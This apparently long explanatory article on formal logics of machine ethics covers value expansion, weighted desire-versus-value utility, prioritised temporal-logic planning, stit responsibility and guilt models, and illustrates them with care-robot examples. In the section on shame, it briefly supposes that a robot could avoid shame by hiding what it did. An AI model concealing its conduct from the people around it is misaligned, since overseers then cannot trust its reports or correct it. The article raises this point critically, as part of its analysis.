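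Lorini's logic of expansion is complete too. A set of "reduction" axioms translates every formula about a future expansion into one about the present, so one can work out what the agent would value without building the changed model. For example, after adding A, the agent values a factual statement B if and only if it already valued B or knows that A and B are equivalent.

Expansion can violate the optional conditions. To preserve realism, the agent may add a value only if it considers that value possible. To preserve consistency, the new value must be true in at least one of the worlds that are already ideal. Under this second restriction, the value the robot learned first would decide the dilemma, since a robot that already valued helping could not add recharging as a value, and vice versa. Lorini left restricted forms of expansion to future work, along with forgetting a value and revising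 the whole list to restore consistency.

### When helping and recharging both count

After the expansion, C*h*, C¬*h*, C*c* and C¬*c* are all true of the care robot. The logic rules out only w4, in which the robot does nothing, so it does not give the robot enough guidance to choose between the charger and the resident.

The result is defensible in some cases. For example, if two residents have fallen and the robot can reach only one, rescuing either may be reasonable. Ciabattoni and colleagues prove that, for their permissions, whatever a designer explicitly allows is permitted as long as it is possible. This makes sense because being permitted to do either of two things does not create a dilemma.

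The corresponding theorem about values is harder to accept:

(VA ∧ K̂A) → CA

If the agent values A and considers it possible, there is a world in its information set where A is true. By the fourth axiom in the table, A is also true in every world at least as good, so the agent can rationally choose A. This holds however trivial A is and however many other values the choice sacrifices. Suppose the designers also want the robot to keep its paintwork unscratched, and lifting a resident always scratches it. The robot can then rationally choose to leave her on the floor to protect its paint.

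Adding more values cannot resolve the conflict, because it can only remove judgements that one world is at least as good as another. Two incomparable worlds therefore remain incomparable however many values are added. Even if helping satisfied ten values and recharging only one, the robot could still rationally recharge.

As an alternative, Lorini suggests counting values, so that world v is at least as good as world w if it satisfies at least as many. Any two worlds are then comparable, if all values have equal weight. With one value for helping and one for recharging, the result is a tie, and the robot may still do either. The count also depends on what the robot knows. For example, its designers might list "the resident is off the floor" and "the resident is out of pain" as values. If the robot is certain that helping achieves both and that nothing else achieves either, the two correspond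 to the same set of worlds and count once. If it learns that she may still be in pain after it lifts her, they count as two values, and the best outcome of helping now beats recharging by two to one, even though the robot is less certain that helping will work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more flexible method by Franz Dietrich and Christian List. They assume a "weighing relation" that compares whole combinations of properties. It could rank helping above recharging, and two minor values together above one that outranks each separately. The designers would have to provide these comparisons, and ten values form 1,024 combinations. Giving each value a weight or a priority would take less work, and Lorini named it as a longer-term aim.

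## Weighing desires against moral values

*A Logic of Evaluation* leaves out desires, so it cannot weigh the care robot's desire to recharge against the value the robot places on helping. Lorini has worked on two ways of doing this. One takes a weighted sum of desires and values, and the other ranks them by priority.

### Adding desire and ideality

Lorini introduced the weighted approach in a 2012 conference paper on moral agency, developed it in an article in *Logique & Analyse*, and summarised it in the slides *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents* (Lorini 2017). It follows the economist John Harsanyi, who treated desires and moral values as two separate influences on preference. (For Amartya Sen, by contrast, a moral value is a ranking of whole preference orderings.)

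The logic has graded operators. Desᵏ A means that the agent desires A with strength *k*, and Valᵏ A means that it values A with strength *k*. The formula moralSensit(*m*) means that the agent has moral sensitivity *m*, which is how much its moral values count relative to its desires. Both *k* and *m* range from 0 to a maximum, max.

An agent whose moral sensitivity *m* is 0 is purely hedonistic and prefers the more pleasant of two options, while an agent whose *m* is max is purely moral and prefers the more ideal one. Most agents are somewhere in between. In the *Journal of Applied Logics*, Lorini compares moral sensitivity to a personality trait that people inherit or acquire from their culture, and that the designer sets in an artificial agent.

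The slides don't print a formula for utility, but their inequalities fit a weighted sum:

utility = *m* × ideality + (max − *m*) × desirability

Suppose max is 10. For the care robot, recharging has desirability 8 and ideality 1, while helping the resident has desirability 1 and ideality 9. The utility of recharging is then *m* + 8(10 − *m*), or 80 − 7*m*. The utility of helping is 9*m* + (10 − *m*), or 10 + 8*m*.

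| Moral sensitivity *m* | Utility of recharging | Utility of helping | The robot prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10 | Recharge |
| 4 | 52 | 42 | Recharge |
| 5 | 45 | 50 | Help |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | Help |

The robot's choice switches between 4 and 5. The BDI formulas could not represent this difference. For a robot with the reverse attitudes, raising *m* would make recharging more likely.

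One can sometimes derive a preference from values alone, without knowing anything about the agent's desires. Suppose an agent values A with strength *k* and B with strength *g*. Lorini states that it prefers A to B if the following holds for every number *h* on the scale:

*m* × *k* > *m* × *g* + (max − *m*) × *h*

Here *h* stands for the unknown desirability of B. The inequality allows for the worst case, in which B is maximally desirable and A is not desirable at all. For the care robot, *k* is 9 and *g* is 1, so the condition is 9*m* > *m* + 10(10 − *m*), which holds from *m* = 6 upwards. At *m* = 5 the robot still prefers to help, but proving this also requires premises about its desires. A designer who wants the robot to be able to justify helping on moral grounds alone should therefore set *m* to at least 6.

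When *m* is at most 4, the care robot meets the corresponding condition for desires, so its preference for recharging follows from its desires no matter how ideal helping is.

### When two values conflict

Moral sensitivity can settle a conflict between a desire and a value, like Adam and Eve's, but it helps much less with a conflict between two values. At maximum sensitivity, the Catholic soldier will ignore every desire but still feel bound by both duties. The weighted sum takes one ideality score for each option, so somebody has to decide how the two duties compare before calculating it.

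Desires can also interfere in such cases. Suppose two residents have fallen and the robot can reach only one. Helping Ada, who is bleeding, has ideality 9 and desirability 1. Helping Ben, who is only bruised, has ideality 8, and it has desirability 7 because his room is next to the charger. The utilities are 10 + 8*m* for Ada and 70 + *m* for Ben, so the robot goes to Ben unless *m* is at least 9. A robot with a sensitivity of 5 would get up from its charger to help Ada if only she had fallen, but would leave her on the floor if Ben had fallen too.

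If the two rescues were equally ideal, the robot's desires would decide between them at every sensitivity below 10. That seems harmless, because the robot would have no moral reason to prefer either resident, and a purely moral robot would be indifferent.

### What a strong desire can outweigh

The main objection to the weighted sum is that it puts desires and values on a common scale, so a strong enough desire can outweigh any value. Whether this is true depends on the scale. If desirability has no upper limit, then for any *m* below the maximum and any given value, some desire is strong enough to outweigh that value.

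Because the scale stops at 10, the inequality above implies that no possible desire can outweigh a moral advantage of *v* points if *m* is greater than 100/(10 + *v*). For the care robot's moral advantage of 8 points, an *m* of 6 is enough. An advantage of 5 points requires an *m* of 7, and an advantage of a single point requires an *m* of 10, at which the robot's desires no longer count.

Trade-offs of this kind seem reasonable when the moral stakes are small. Most people think it acceptable, for example, to break a trivial promise to avoid severe pain. Such trade-offs are more worrying when the robot might abandon an injured person, since whether it does so depends on a few numbers that somebody chose.

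Those numbers are also hard to interpret. If the designers halved both of the care robot's desirability scores, its choice would switch between *m* = 3 and *m* = 4 instead of between 4 and 5. The logic doesn't specify how many points of ideality equal one point of desirability, so a sensitivity of 4 can be interpreted only alongside the scores.

Economists use similar formulas, but they can estimate the weights from people's behaviour. In *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021), a person's utility is the value of their material payoff plus a weighted term for how well the action fits their personal norms. This function outperforms those based on social norms or social preferences, though the paper calls it a first candidate. A robot's designers have no such behaviour to fit, unless they decide the robot should weigh things as people do.

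Another formula from economics avoids a second scale. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) gives each consumer a degree of morality between 0 and 1. To evaluate a strategy, the consumer works out the ordinary payoff they would get if every other consumer switched to it with a probability equal to that degree. They need not believe that anyone will switch. With a degree of 0, they consider only what others actually do. With a degree of 1, they ask, like Kant, what would happen if everyone acted as they do. However, the formula applies to symmetric games, in which everyone has the same options. A resident on the floor can't do to the robot what the robot can do to her, so the formula would be little use here.

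### Values about whole plans

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) replaces the weights with priorities. It also redefines a value as a statement about everything that happens while the robot carries out a plan.

A plan is a finite sequence of actions. The designer specifies the conditions under which each action makes a basic statement true or false, and anything that no action changes stays as it was. Given a starting state, a plan therefore produces exactly one *history*, a sequence of states and actions. Values are formulas of linear temporal logic, which adds four main operators to propositional logic:

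- X A: A is true in the next state.
- A U B: A stays true until B is true.
- F A: A is true at some point ("eventually").
- G A: A is true from now on ("always").

(The paper defines G A as ¬(⊤ U A), where ⊤ is a statement that is always true. A negation sign is missing before the last A. Taken literally, the definition turns the value "never be dangerous" into "always be dangerous".)

Some dilemmas disappear when values and desires are expressed as temporal formulas. If the care robot has the value F *h* and the desire F *c*, it can satisfy both by helping the resident first and recharging afterwards. A conflict remains only if the battery won't last that long, or if the designers wrote a stricter formula, such as one that requires the robot to recharge immediately.

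A *moral conflict*, in this framework, is a situation in which no plan of any length satisfies all of the agent's values. Some conflicts arise only from certain starting states, such as one in which the robot's battery is low. A conflict is *physical* if it arises from every starting state, given what the robot's actions can do. It is *logical* if it arises from every starting state no matter what actions can do, as with the values "the door is always open" and "the door is eventually closed". A designer may be able to prevent the first kind of conflict by charging the robot more often, and a physical one by improving the hardware, but can prevent a logical one only by changing the values.

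### Putting values in order

An agent in a moral conflict has to give up some of its values temporarily. Choosing a plan that gives up as few values as possible is not enough to resolve the conflict well. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can satisfy either "do not kill humans" or "do not leave the door open". Each option gives up one value, so this rule allows either. The same problem arose in *A Logic of Evaluation*, where a robot could rationally leave a resident on the floor to protect its own paintwork.

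Grandi and colleagues solve it by sorting the values into levels, with the most important at level 1. They then compare plans as follows:

*Plan B is at least as good as plan A if both satisfy the same values at every level, or if, at the first level where they differ, B satisfies every value that A satisfies and at least one more.*

If each plan satisfies a value at that level that the other does not, the plans are incomparable, whatever values they satisfy at lower levels. A "quantitative" alternative counts the values each plan satisfies at each level, as Lorini had suggested for comparing worlds.

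The choice between the qualitative and quantitative comparisons matters when values conflict. Suppose that helping Ada and helping Ben are both level-1 values, and calling a nurse is a level-2 value. One plan helps Ada, and the other helps Ben and then calls a nurse. On the qualitative comparison the plans are incomparable, so the robot may choose the one without the call. On the quantitative comparison they tie at level 1, and the second plan is better because it includes the call. That is the better answer if helping Ada and helping Ben matter equally, but counting values would also treat saving someone from a fire and protecting someone from a draught as equal if they were on the same level.

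### The level at which desires count

Desires occupy their own level, and the agent's *degree of morality*, μ, is the position of that level. If there are two levels of values, μ can be 1, 2 or 3. At 1 the desires come before all the values, and at 3 they come after them.

In the paper's example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air-horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its level-1 value is never to be dangerous, and its level-2 value is never to be annoying. It desires to reach its destination and to do so without delay.

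| | Ask, then move | Sound the horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Never dangerous | Satisfied | Satisfied, except near the theatre |
| Never annoying | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Reaches its destination | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Reaches it without delay | Not satisfied | Satisfied |

The robot's choice depends on μ and on where it is:

| μ | Order of priority | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
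|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Danger, annoyance, desires | Asks | Asks |
| 2 | Danger, desires, annoyance | Sounds the horn | Asks |
| 1 | Desires, danger, annoyance | Sounds the horn | Sounds the horn |

Grandi and colleagues recommend restricting this robot to 2 and 3, so that its goals never override safety. With this restriction, no desire, however strong, can make the robot sound its horn near the theatre. To get the same guarantee from a weighted sum, a designer would have to work out the strongest possible desire and set the weights accordingly.

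They suggest lowering μ from 3 to 2 when the robot is making an urgent delivery to an operation in progress. This produces sensible behaviour, but it is odd to describe the robot as "less moral" when it is acting on a patient's need for blood, which is surely a moral reason. A designer could instead leave μ alone and add a value such as "blood reaches an operation without delay", ranked above the value of not being annoying.

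The extremes of μ also differ from those of moral sensitivity. A robot with *m* = 0 ignores its values completely, whereas a robot with μ = 1 still uses them to choose between plans that satisfy its desires equally well. A robot with the highest *m* ignores its desires, whereas a robot with the highest μ still uses them to break ties.

### Finding a good plan

A program can easily check which of two plans is better. It simulates both, checks every value against the two histories, and goes down the levels until it finds a difference. Finding the best plan is much harder, as the complexity results show.

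| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is one given plan at least as good as another? | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Can any plan satisfy all the values? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a given subset of the values give up as few as possible? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is there a better plan of at most a given length? | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that need only a moderate amount of memory, and no known method solves them quickly in all cases. Ordinary planning with a single goal is PSPACE-complete too, so having several values and desires doesn't put the problem in a harder class. But a robot often can't guarantee that it has found the best plan, and Grandi and colleagues call for faster methods that find nearly the best one.

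The easy comparison is still useful for explanation. If a nurse asks why the hospital robot did not use its horn, the robot can compare that plan with the one it chose and report the level that decided between them. It asked instead of using its horn because it ranks not annoying people above arriving on time. With a weighted sum, the robot would have to refer to all the scores and weights together.

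### Planning around other agents

In 2023, Grandi, Lorini and Parker, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, extended the framework to several agents with the same values. Their example is a childcare robot called Rob that shares toys between two children, Adam and Beth. The values, in order of priority, are:

1. Subsistence: Adam ends up with at least one toy, and so does Beth (two separate values).
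2. Property: nobody ever takes a toy from somebody else.
3. Equality: both children end up with the same number of toys.

The values of subsistence and equality concern the final outcome, whereas the value of property forbids a kind of action at every step. The same language can therefore express both consequentialist values and deontological ones, which restrict what agents may do.

If Rob starts with two toys, it can give one to each child and satisfy everything. If it has only one toy, it can't satisfy all the values, and the best plan is to give the toy to one child. But if equality ranks above subsistence instead, the best plan is for Rob to keep the toy, because both children then have none. Comparing plans can't show that this ranking is bad.

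These results assume a *joint* plan, in which a central planner decides what everyone does. If Rob chooses only its own actions, the outcome also depends on what the children do. An optimist then judges each plan by its best possible outcome and a pessimist by its worst, as in Lorini's logic of desire.

Both can fail to distinguish a good plan from a bad one. Suppose Rob starts with all the toys and is a pessimist. Whatever Rob does, Adam could block every move while Beth moves the toys around so as to violate as many values as possible. Every plan then has the same worst outcome, so Rob has no reason to avoid taking a toy from a child. An optimistic Rob would avoid it, because taking a toy violates the value of property even in the best case.

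Optimism fails when another agent could do the job. Suppose that several agents want a bin emptied. The best outcome of doing nothing is that another agent empties it, which is just as good as emptying it oneself. An optimist is therefore indifferent between emptying the bin and doing nothing, and if all the agents are optimists, the bin may stay full.

Grandi and colleagues propose that agents should also anticipate blame. Roughly, an agent is passively to blame for a violation it could have prevented, and actively to blame for one it made certain. An agent risks passive blame if it leaves the bin alone, but not if it empties it. Rob is to blame in both ways if it takes a toy. If it takes none, it is not to blame for a violation of property, even if Adam then takes one from Beth. The pessimist seems to have missed that a robot's own conduct matters even when others can spoil the result.

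The paper does not turn blame into a complete ranking of plans. One would still have to decide, for example, whether to risk blame for a minor violation to prevent a serious one by somebody else. Detecting either sort of blame is PSPACE-complete, as is comparing two individual plans optimistically or pessimistically. A program has to simulate only one history for a joint plan, but an individual plan can lead to many, depending on what the other agents do.

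### Objections to a strict ranking

Grandi and colleagues considered numerical weights but rejected them because they wanted to guarantee that many lesser values, such as politeness, could never together override an important one, such as safety. The drawback is that if a higher value favours a plan even slightly, no benefit at a lower level can outweigh it.

Suppose a care home programs its robot to rank "never enter a room without permission" above "help anyone who has fallen". A resident falls and loses consciousness, so she can't give permission, and the robot waits outside. If the care home reverses the order, the robot will help her, but it will also walk in on anyone who has slipped and would rather get up alone. The care home probably wants serious injuries to outweigh privacy and privacy to outweigh minor falls, and neither order of these two values achieves that.

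A designer can write exceptions into the formulas, such as "never enter without permission unless someone inside is seriously hurt". This works well for a few foreseeable cases, and anyone can read the exception and object to it. But somebody has to make the trade-off behind each exception in advance, and a robot in a busy care home might need hundreds of exceptions.

A related difficulty is that a formula is either true or false of a history, so the system is less suited to values that agents satisfy by degrees, as Grandi and colleagues acknowledge. If every available plan includes a dangerous step, then every plan violates "never be dangerous", and a plan with ten dangerous steps is no worse at that level than a plan with one. This is the problem of contrary-to-duty obligations again, and the designer can solve it in a similar way by adding a value, such as "take at most one dangerous step",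 that still applies after the original is violated. Grandi and colleagues mention an earlier model by Louise Dennis and others that tracks repeated violations, though only for values that concern single actions.

Uncertainty makes strict ranking harder to defend. In both papers, the agents know the starting state and the effects of every action. In a real hospital, almost any movement carries some small risk of hurting someone. If level 1 requires the robot to minimise that risk, it must choose the safest plan even if the difference is one in a billion. The lower levels would then hardly ever matter, and the robot would probably stay parked. A designer could set a threshold below which risks don't count, but somebody has to choose that number, as with moral sensitivity.

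Other researchers have studied planning under uncertainty. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023) introduces a language for preferences over temporal goals, where earlier work had used a prioritised list. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, let an agent consider several moral theories when the results of its actions are uncertain. They use the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection, in which one imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes and asks whether it was defensible given what one knew at the time. Their test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

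Combining strict priorities with weights may be best for a care robot. Its designers could rank a few grave values strictly, such as not injuring anyone, and use a weighted sum to choose among plans that do equally well on them. The robot's desire to recharge could then outweigh tidying the room, but not helping a resident off the floor.

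## Choice, responsibility and guilt

Suppose the care robot goes to its charger, and a passing nurse lifts the resident off the floor. The resident ends up no worse off than if the robot had helped, but most people would still say that the robot acted wrongly. To judge what an agent did, a logic has to represent which options the agent had and which outcomes depended on its choice, as stit ("seeing to it that") logic does.

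### Choices as sets of futures

Stit logic uses time trees like those of Rao and Georgeff. A *moment* is a point in the tree, and a *history* is a complete path through it. The histories that pass through a moment fall into groups called the agent's *choice cells*, one for each action open to the agent. By acting, an agent confines the future to one cell, or, as Aldo Iván Ramírez Abarca describes it in his thesis *Logics of Responsibility*, constrains the possible futures. Other agents and chance determine which history in the cell becomes actual.

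In the table, the robot's choice cells are the rows and the nurse's are the columns.

| | The nurse comes | The nurse stays away |
|---|---|---|
| The robot helps | h1: the resident is off the floor | h2: the resident is off the floor |
| The robot recharges | h3: the resident is off the floor | h4: the resident is still on the floor |

A formula is true or false at a moment on a particular history. The basic operator, [α]A, means that agent α sees to it that A:

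*[α]A is true on a history if and only if A is true on every history in the choice cell of α that contains it.*

Let *u* stand for "the resident is off the floor". On h2, the robot sees to it that *u*, because *u* is true throughout its row. On h3, *u* is true but the robot does not see to it, because its row also contains h4, where *u* is false. The nurse sees to it instead, because *u* is true throughout the nurse's column. On h1, both see to it that *u*, since either one's action would have been enough.

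This operator gives agents too much credit, because everything inevitable is true throughout every cell. The robot would see to it that the sun rises. The *deliberative* operator therefore also requires that the outcome could have failed:

*α deliberatively sees to it that A if and only if [α]A is true and A is false on at least one history through the moment.*

If □A means that A is true on every history through the moment, we can write this as [α]A ∧ ¬□A. On h2, the robot deliberatively sees to it that *u*, because *u* is false on h4. If the nurse were certain to come, *u* would be true on every remaining history, so the robot would no longer deliberatively see to it that *u*, though it would still deliberatively see to it that it helps.

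Choices must satisfy two constraints. First, a choice made today cannot distinguish between two histories that separate only tomorrow. Second, every combination of different agents' simultaneous choices must be possible, so no agent can remove another's options by a simultaneous choice. Under this independence requirement, two robots cannot both have the option of occupying the last free charger now, so a designer has to describe their options as *trying* to occupy it.

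### What an agent ought to do

The philosopher John Horty, in the 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, rejected Chisholm and Meinong's view that an agent ought to do something exactly when it ought to be that the agent does it. Horty gives each history a value and compares actions instead of histories. One action is at least as good as another if, whatever the other agents do, none of its possible results is worse than any result of the other action. An action is optimal if no other action is better in this sense. Horty's ought, written ⊙[α]A, then has this definition:

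*α ought to see to it that A if and only if A is true on every history in every optimal action of α.*

The table gives values for two situations. In the first, the robot can help or recharge, as before. In the second, it can lift the resident now or wait beside her. Lifting works only if the nurse comes to steady her.

| Situation | The robot's action | The nurse comes | The nurse stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
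| Fall | Helps | 10 | 8 |
| Fall | Recharges | 10 | 0 |
| Risky lift | Lifts her now | 10 | 0 |
| Risky lift | Waits with her | 5 | 5 |

After the fall, helping is as good as recharging if the nurse comes and better if she does not. Helping is therefore the only optimal action, so by Horty's definition the robot ought to help. But it is false that it *ought to be* the case that the robot helps, because the robot recharges in one of the two best histories. The impersonal ought depends only on the best histories, and the nurse comes in both, so under it the robot may rely on her. The optimists in the previous section left the bin full for the same reason.

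With the risky lift, the two oughts differ in the other direction. The robot lifts the resident on the single best history, so it ought to be that it lifts her. But lifting is better than waiting only if the nurse comes, so neither action is better in every case. Both are therefore optimal, and the robot has no obligation to lift. This is the right result, since a robot that followed the impersonal ought would risk dropping her just because the best outcome is possible.

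Horty's definition is too cautious, though, because it doesn't use probabilities. If the nurse almost always came, lifting would usually be better, but both actions would still be optimal under the definition.

Pigozzi and van der Torre, in the *Journal of Applied Logics*, list moral luck and procrastination among the open challenges for logics of agency. Moral luck arises if the robot waits and the nurse does come, because lifting would then have been better. Horty's ought does not imply that the robot did wrong, but he also considered a version that holds the other agents' actual choices fixed, which does imply it. Under that version, whether the robot did wrong depends on the nurse's choice, which it could neither control nor foresee.

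Procrastination raises a similar question about an agent's own later choices. Suppose the robot can either call the nurse or promise the resident to come back with a cushion. Promising and coming back would be best, but if the robot promises, it will forget, which is worse than calling the nurse. "Possibilists" hold that it ought to promise, because it could keep the promise, while "actualists" hold that it ought to call the nurse, because it would not. For a robot with a known fault, the actualist's advice seems safer, though it excuses the robot from the best course because of that fault.

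### What the agent knew and believed

An agent may do the wrong thing because it is misinformed. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) illustrates this with a case inspired by the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly for anyone who has eaten in the past eight hours. The patient ate an hour before admission, but because of a mistake in his chart, the anaesthesiologist believes his stomach is empty. She gives the anaesthetic and he dies.

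Their logic has three oughts. To see how they differ, suppose the histories have these values:

| | Empty stomach (what she believes) | Full stomach (the truth) |
|---|---|---|
| She gives the anaesthetic | 10 | −100 |
| She withholds it | 0 | 0 |

- The *objective* ought is Horty's, applied to the actual situation. The patient's stomach is full, so she ought to withhold the anaesthetic.
- The *subjective* ought compares actions across all the situations she cannot rule out by what she knows. She does not know that his stomach is empty, since it isn't. Neither action is better in both columns, so she has no obligation either way.
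- The *doxastic* ought ("doxastic" means "concerning belief") requires whatever all the actions with the highest expected value have in common. She is certain that his stomach is empty, so giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of 10 and withholding it 0. She ought to give it.

The doxastic ought fits the usual judgement that she caused the death but is not culpable. Unlike Horty's ought, it also depends on how much is at stake. With these values, she ought to give the anaesthetic only if she thinks the probability of an empty stomach is above 10/11, or about 91%.

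In this logic, believing something means giving it probability 1. Such beliefs are hard to revise, because ordinary probability theory does not define what to think after learning something that had probability 0. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore start from conditional probabilities, which remain defined in such cases. If a colleague told the anaesthesiologist about the meal, she could revise her belief, and her doxastic obligation would change with it.

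However, this excuse covers too many cases. The anaesthesiologist is blameless because she had good reason to trust the chart. A doctor who never looked at the chart but felt equally certain would assign the same probabilities and so have the same obligation. To distinguish the two, one would have to ask whether the doctor ought to have checked the chart earlier.

### Three kinds of responsibility

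*A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) adds intentions to this logic. It uses three categories of responsibility from Broersen's earlier work. Causal responsibility concerns who brought something about, informational responsibility concerns whether they did so consciously, and motivational responsibility concerns whether they did so intentionally. Each has an active form, for contributions, and a passive form, for omissions. The operator K means "α knows that", and I means "α intends that".

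| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [α]A | A ∧ ¬[α]¬A |
| Informational | K[α]A | A ∧ K¬[α]¬A |
| Motivational | I[α]A | A ∧ I¬[α]¬A |

Suppose the robot recharges, the nurse stays away and the resident remains on the floor. The robot is not actively responsible, since the nurse might have come. It is passively responsible in the causal sense because it did not prevent the resident from remaining on the floor. If it knew that it was not preventing this, it is also responsible in the informational sense, and if it intended not to prevent it, also in the motivational sense.

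These formulas need some repairs. The one for causal omissions is equivalent to A, because an agent that sees to it that ¬A makes A false, so ¬[α]¬A is true whenever A is. Every agent is then passively responsible for everything that happens. Naumov and Tao (2023) discuss a stricter idea, *counterfactual* responsibility, which, like passive blame in the previous section, requires that the agent could have prevented the outcome. In stit terms, one could add the condition that some choice open to the agent would have guaranteed ¬A. The robot meets this condition, because helping would have got the resident off the floor.

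The formula for active motivational responsibility has a different problem. I[α]A is also true of an agent that intends to bring A about and fails, so one has to add [α]A to describe an intentional success. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen do add it, in effect, when they grade praise and blame. If an agent ought to see to it that A in all three senses of "ought", and does so, it deserves more praise the further down this table it comes:

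| Praise | Did it know that it was seeing to it that A? | Did it intend to? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | No | No |
| Low | No | Yes |
| Middle | Yes | No |
| Highest | Yes | Yes |

The same four degrees apply to blame for failing to see to it that A. (The formula for "low" blame contains [α]A where it should have ¬[α]A, which makes it contradictory.) The ranking gives knowledge more weight than intention. Suppose one carer wants a patient to go without his medicine, and hands him a bottle that she correctly believes, but does not know, is the wrong one. Another carer knowingly skips the medicine because she is running late, although she doesn't want him to go without it. On this scale the second carer deserves more blame, but many people would disagree.

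### Guilt, pride and reproach as formulas

An agent that can attribute responsibility can also evaluate itself and others. In *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014) treat guilt, pride, moral approval and moral disapproval as ways of attributing responsibility. The four emotions differ in whose conduct the agent is judging and whether that conduct meets or violates the agent's ideals.

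| | The agent holds itself responsible | The agent holds someone else responsible |
|---|---|---|
| For violating an ideal | Guilt | Moral disapproval, or reproach |
| For meeting an ideal | Moral pride | Moral approval |

In a simplified notation, agent *i* feels guilty about A if A goes against its ideals and it believes itself responsible for A:

Guiltᵢ A = Idealᵢ ¬A ∧ Belᵢ Respᵢ A

Replacing ¬A with A gives pride. Replacing the second subscript in Respᵢ with *j* gives reproach, as when a nurse blames the robot for staying at its charger.

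The underlying logic extends stit with three kinds of knowledge: what agents know before they choose, what they know after choosing but before they learn the others' choices, and what they know once all the choices are public. Guilt can arise at different points in this sequence. A robot whose own choice guarantees a bad outcome can know this as soon as it has chosen, but a robot that recharges hoping the nurse will come can feel guilty about the outcome only when it learns that she has not.

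The article also covers collective responsibility and collective guilt. Suppose it takes two robots to lift a resident, and both stay at their chargers. Neither robot could have changed the outcome given what the other did, so neither is responsible under a strict counterfactual test. The pair is responsible, since together they could have lifted him.

Shame is different because it need not involve having done anything. Adam and Longin (2013), in *Shame*, cite Jon Elster's distinction that people who feel guilty see themselves as having done something bad, while people who feel ashamed see themselves as bad. Following an analysis by Castelfranchi and Poggi, they formalise the case of a doctor who is ashamed in front of a patient for not knowing a new medicine. Four conditions have to hold:

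1. The doctor believes that the patient believes that the doctor does not know the medicine.
2. The doctor believes that, in the patient's eyes, this makes someone a bad doctor.
3. The doctor believes that both of them share the standard of being a good doctor.
4. The doctor wants the patient to think that the doctor meets it.

None of the conditions for shame involves a choice. The standards are box formulas, true in all of the agent's ideal worlds, and they need not be moral, since people can be ashamed of their nose or of being poor. Adam and Longin suggest that an agent could use anticipated shame as a reason not to act. This seems risky for a care robot. The first condition is false if nobody finds out, so the robot could also avoid shame in front of others, though not guilt, by hiding what it did.

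These formulas describe only the judgement involved in an emotion. According to the psychological theory that Adam and Longin adopt, an emotion also includes a feeling, a bodily response, an expression and a tendency to act. A robot can make the judgement without having any of the rest.

### Guilt as a number

The formulas do not measure how strong guilt is or how it influences choice. For that, Lorini turned to game theory. Each outcome has a degree of ideality, and each agent has a sensitivity to the norm, κ, which is zero or more:

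guilt = κ × (best ideality the agent could have reached − ideality of the actual outcome)

The "best ideality" is the highest ideality the agent could have achieved by acting differently while the others did what they actually did. The difference between this and the ideality actually achieved measures the agent's responsibility for the violation. Subtracting guilt from the agent's ordinary payoff gives the utility that guides its choice.

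Lorini bases ideality on John Rawls's idea that a fair society allows inequalities only if they benefit the less advantaged. The higher the worst-off player's payoff, the more ideal the outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The calculation for player 1 is as follows.

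| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's payoff | Ideality | Best ideality within player 1's reach | Guilt | Payoff minus guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 1 | κ | −κ |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3κ | 5 − 3κ |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Without guilt, a player whose partner cooperates gains by defecting, since 5 is more than 3. With guilt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if 3 ≥ 5 − 3κ for both players, which means κ ≥ 2/3. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every κ, because a player who cooperates with a defector gets −κ instead of 1.

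A player also has to trust its partner enough. If it thinks that its partner will cooperate with probability *q*, and κ is at least 2/3, then cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

*q* ≥ (1 + κ) / (4κ − 1)

At κ = 2/3 the player has to be certain that its partner will cooperate. At κ = 1 it needs a probability of 2/3, and at κ = 2 only 3/7. However high κ is, the required probability stays above 1/4.

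In the second row of the table, a player who cooperates and is cheated feels guilty, because the worst-off player, in this case the cheated player itself, would have been better off if it had defected too. Few people would call this guilt, but in the model it discourages the player from letting itself be exploited.

The formula also makes guilt depend on luck. If the values in the risky-lift example are degrees of ideality, the robot's guilt is 5κ both when it lifts the resident and the nurse stays away, and when it waits and the nurse comes. The robot can thus be guilty whichever option it chooses, for failing to predict what the nurse would do. Guilt in Lorini's formula depends on the actual outcome, whereas the doxastic ought depends on what the robot believed.

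In this model, an agent that feels guilt makes the same choices as one that just adds κ × ideality to its payoff, even when it is unsure what the others will do. The best ideality the agent could reach depends only on what the others do, so it is the same for all of the agent's options and cancels out when the agent compares them. Adding κ × ideality is the weighted sum of the previous section in another form, with payoffs as desirability and κ equal to *m* / (max − *m*). The guilt term affects how satisfied the agent is afterwards and how it would explain its choice.

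### Simulations of guilt

Sensitive agents could be easy to exploit. Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor (2013), in *Moral Guilt*, tested this with simulated agents that differed only in their sensitivity, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. At each of 5,000 steps, the program paired the agents at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agents learned by *fictitious play*, in which each agent assumes its partner will cooperate as often as in their past meetings and chooses its best response. Their first moves were random.

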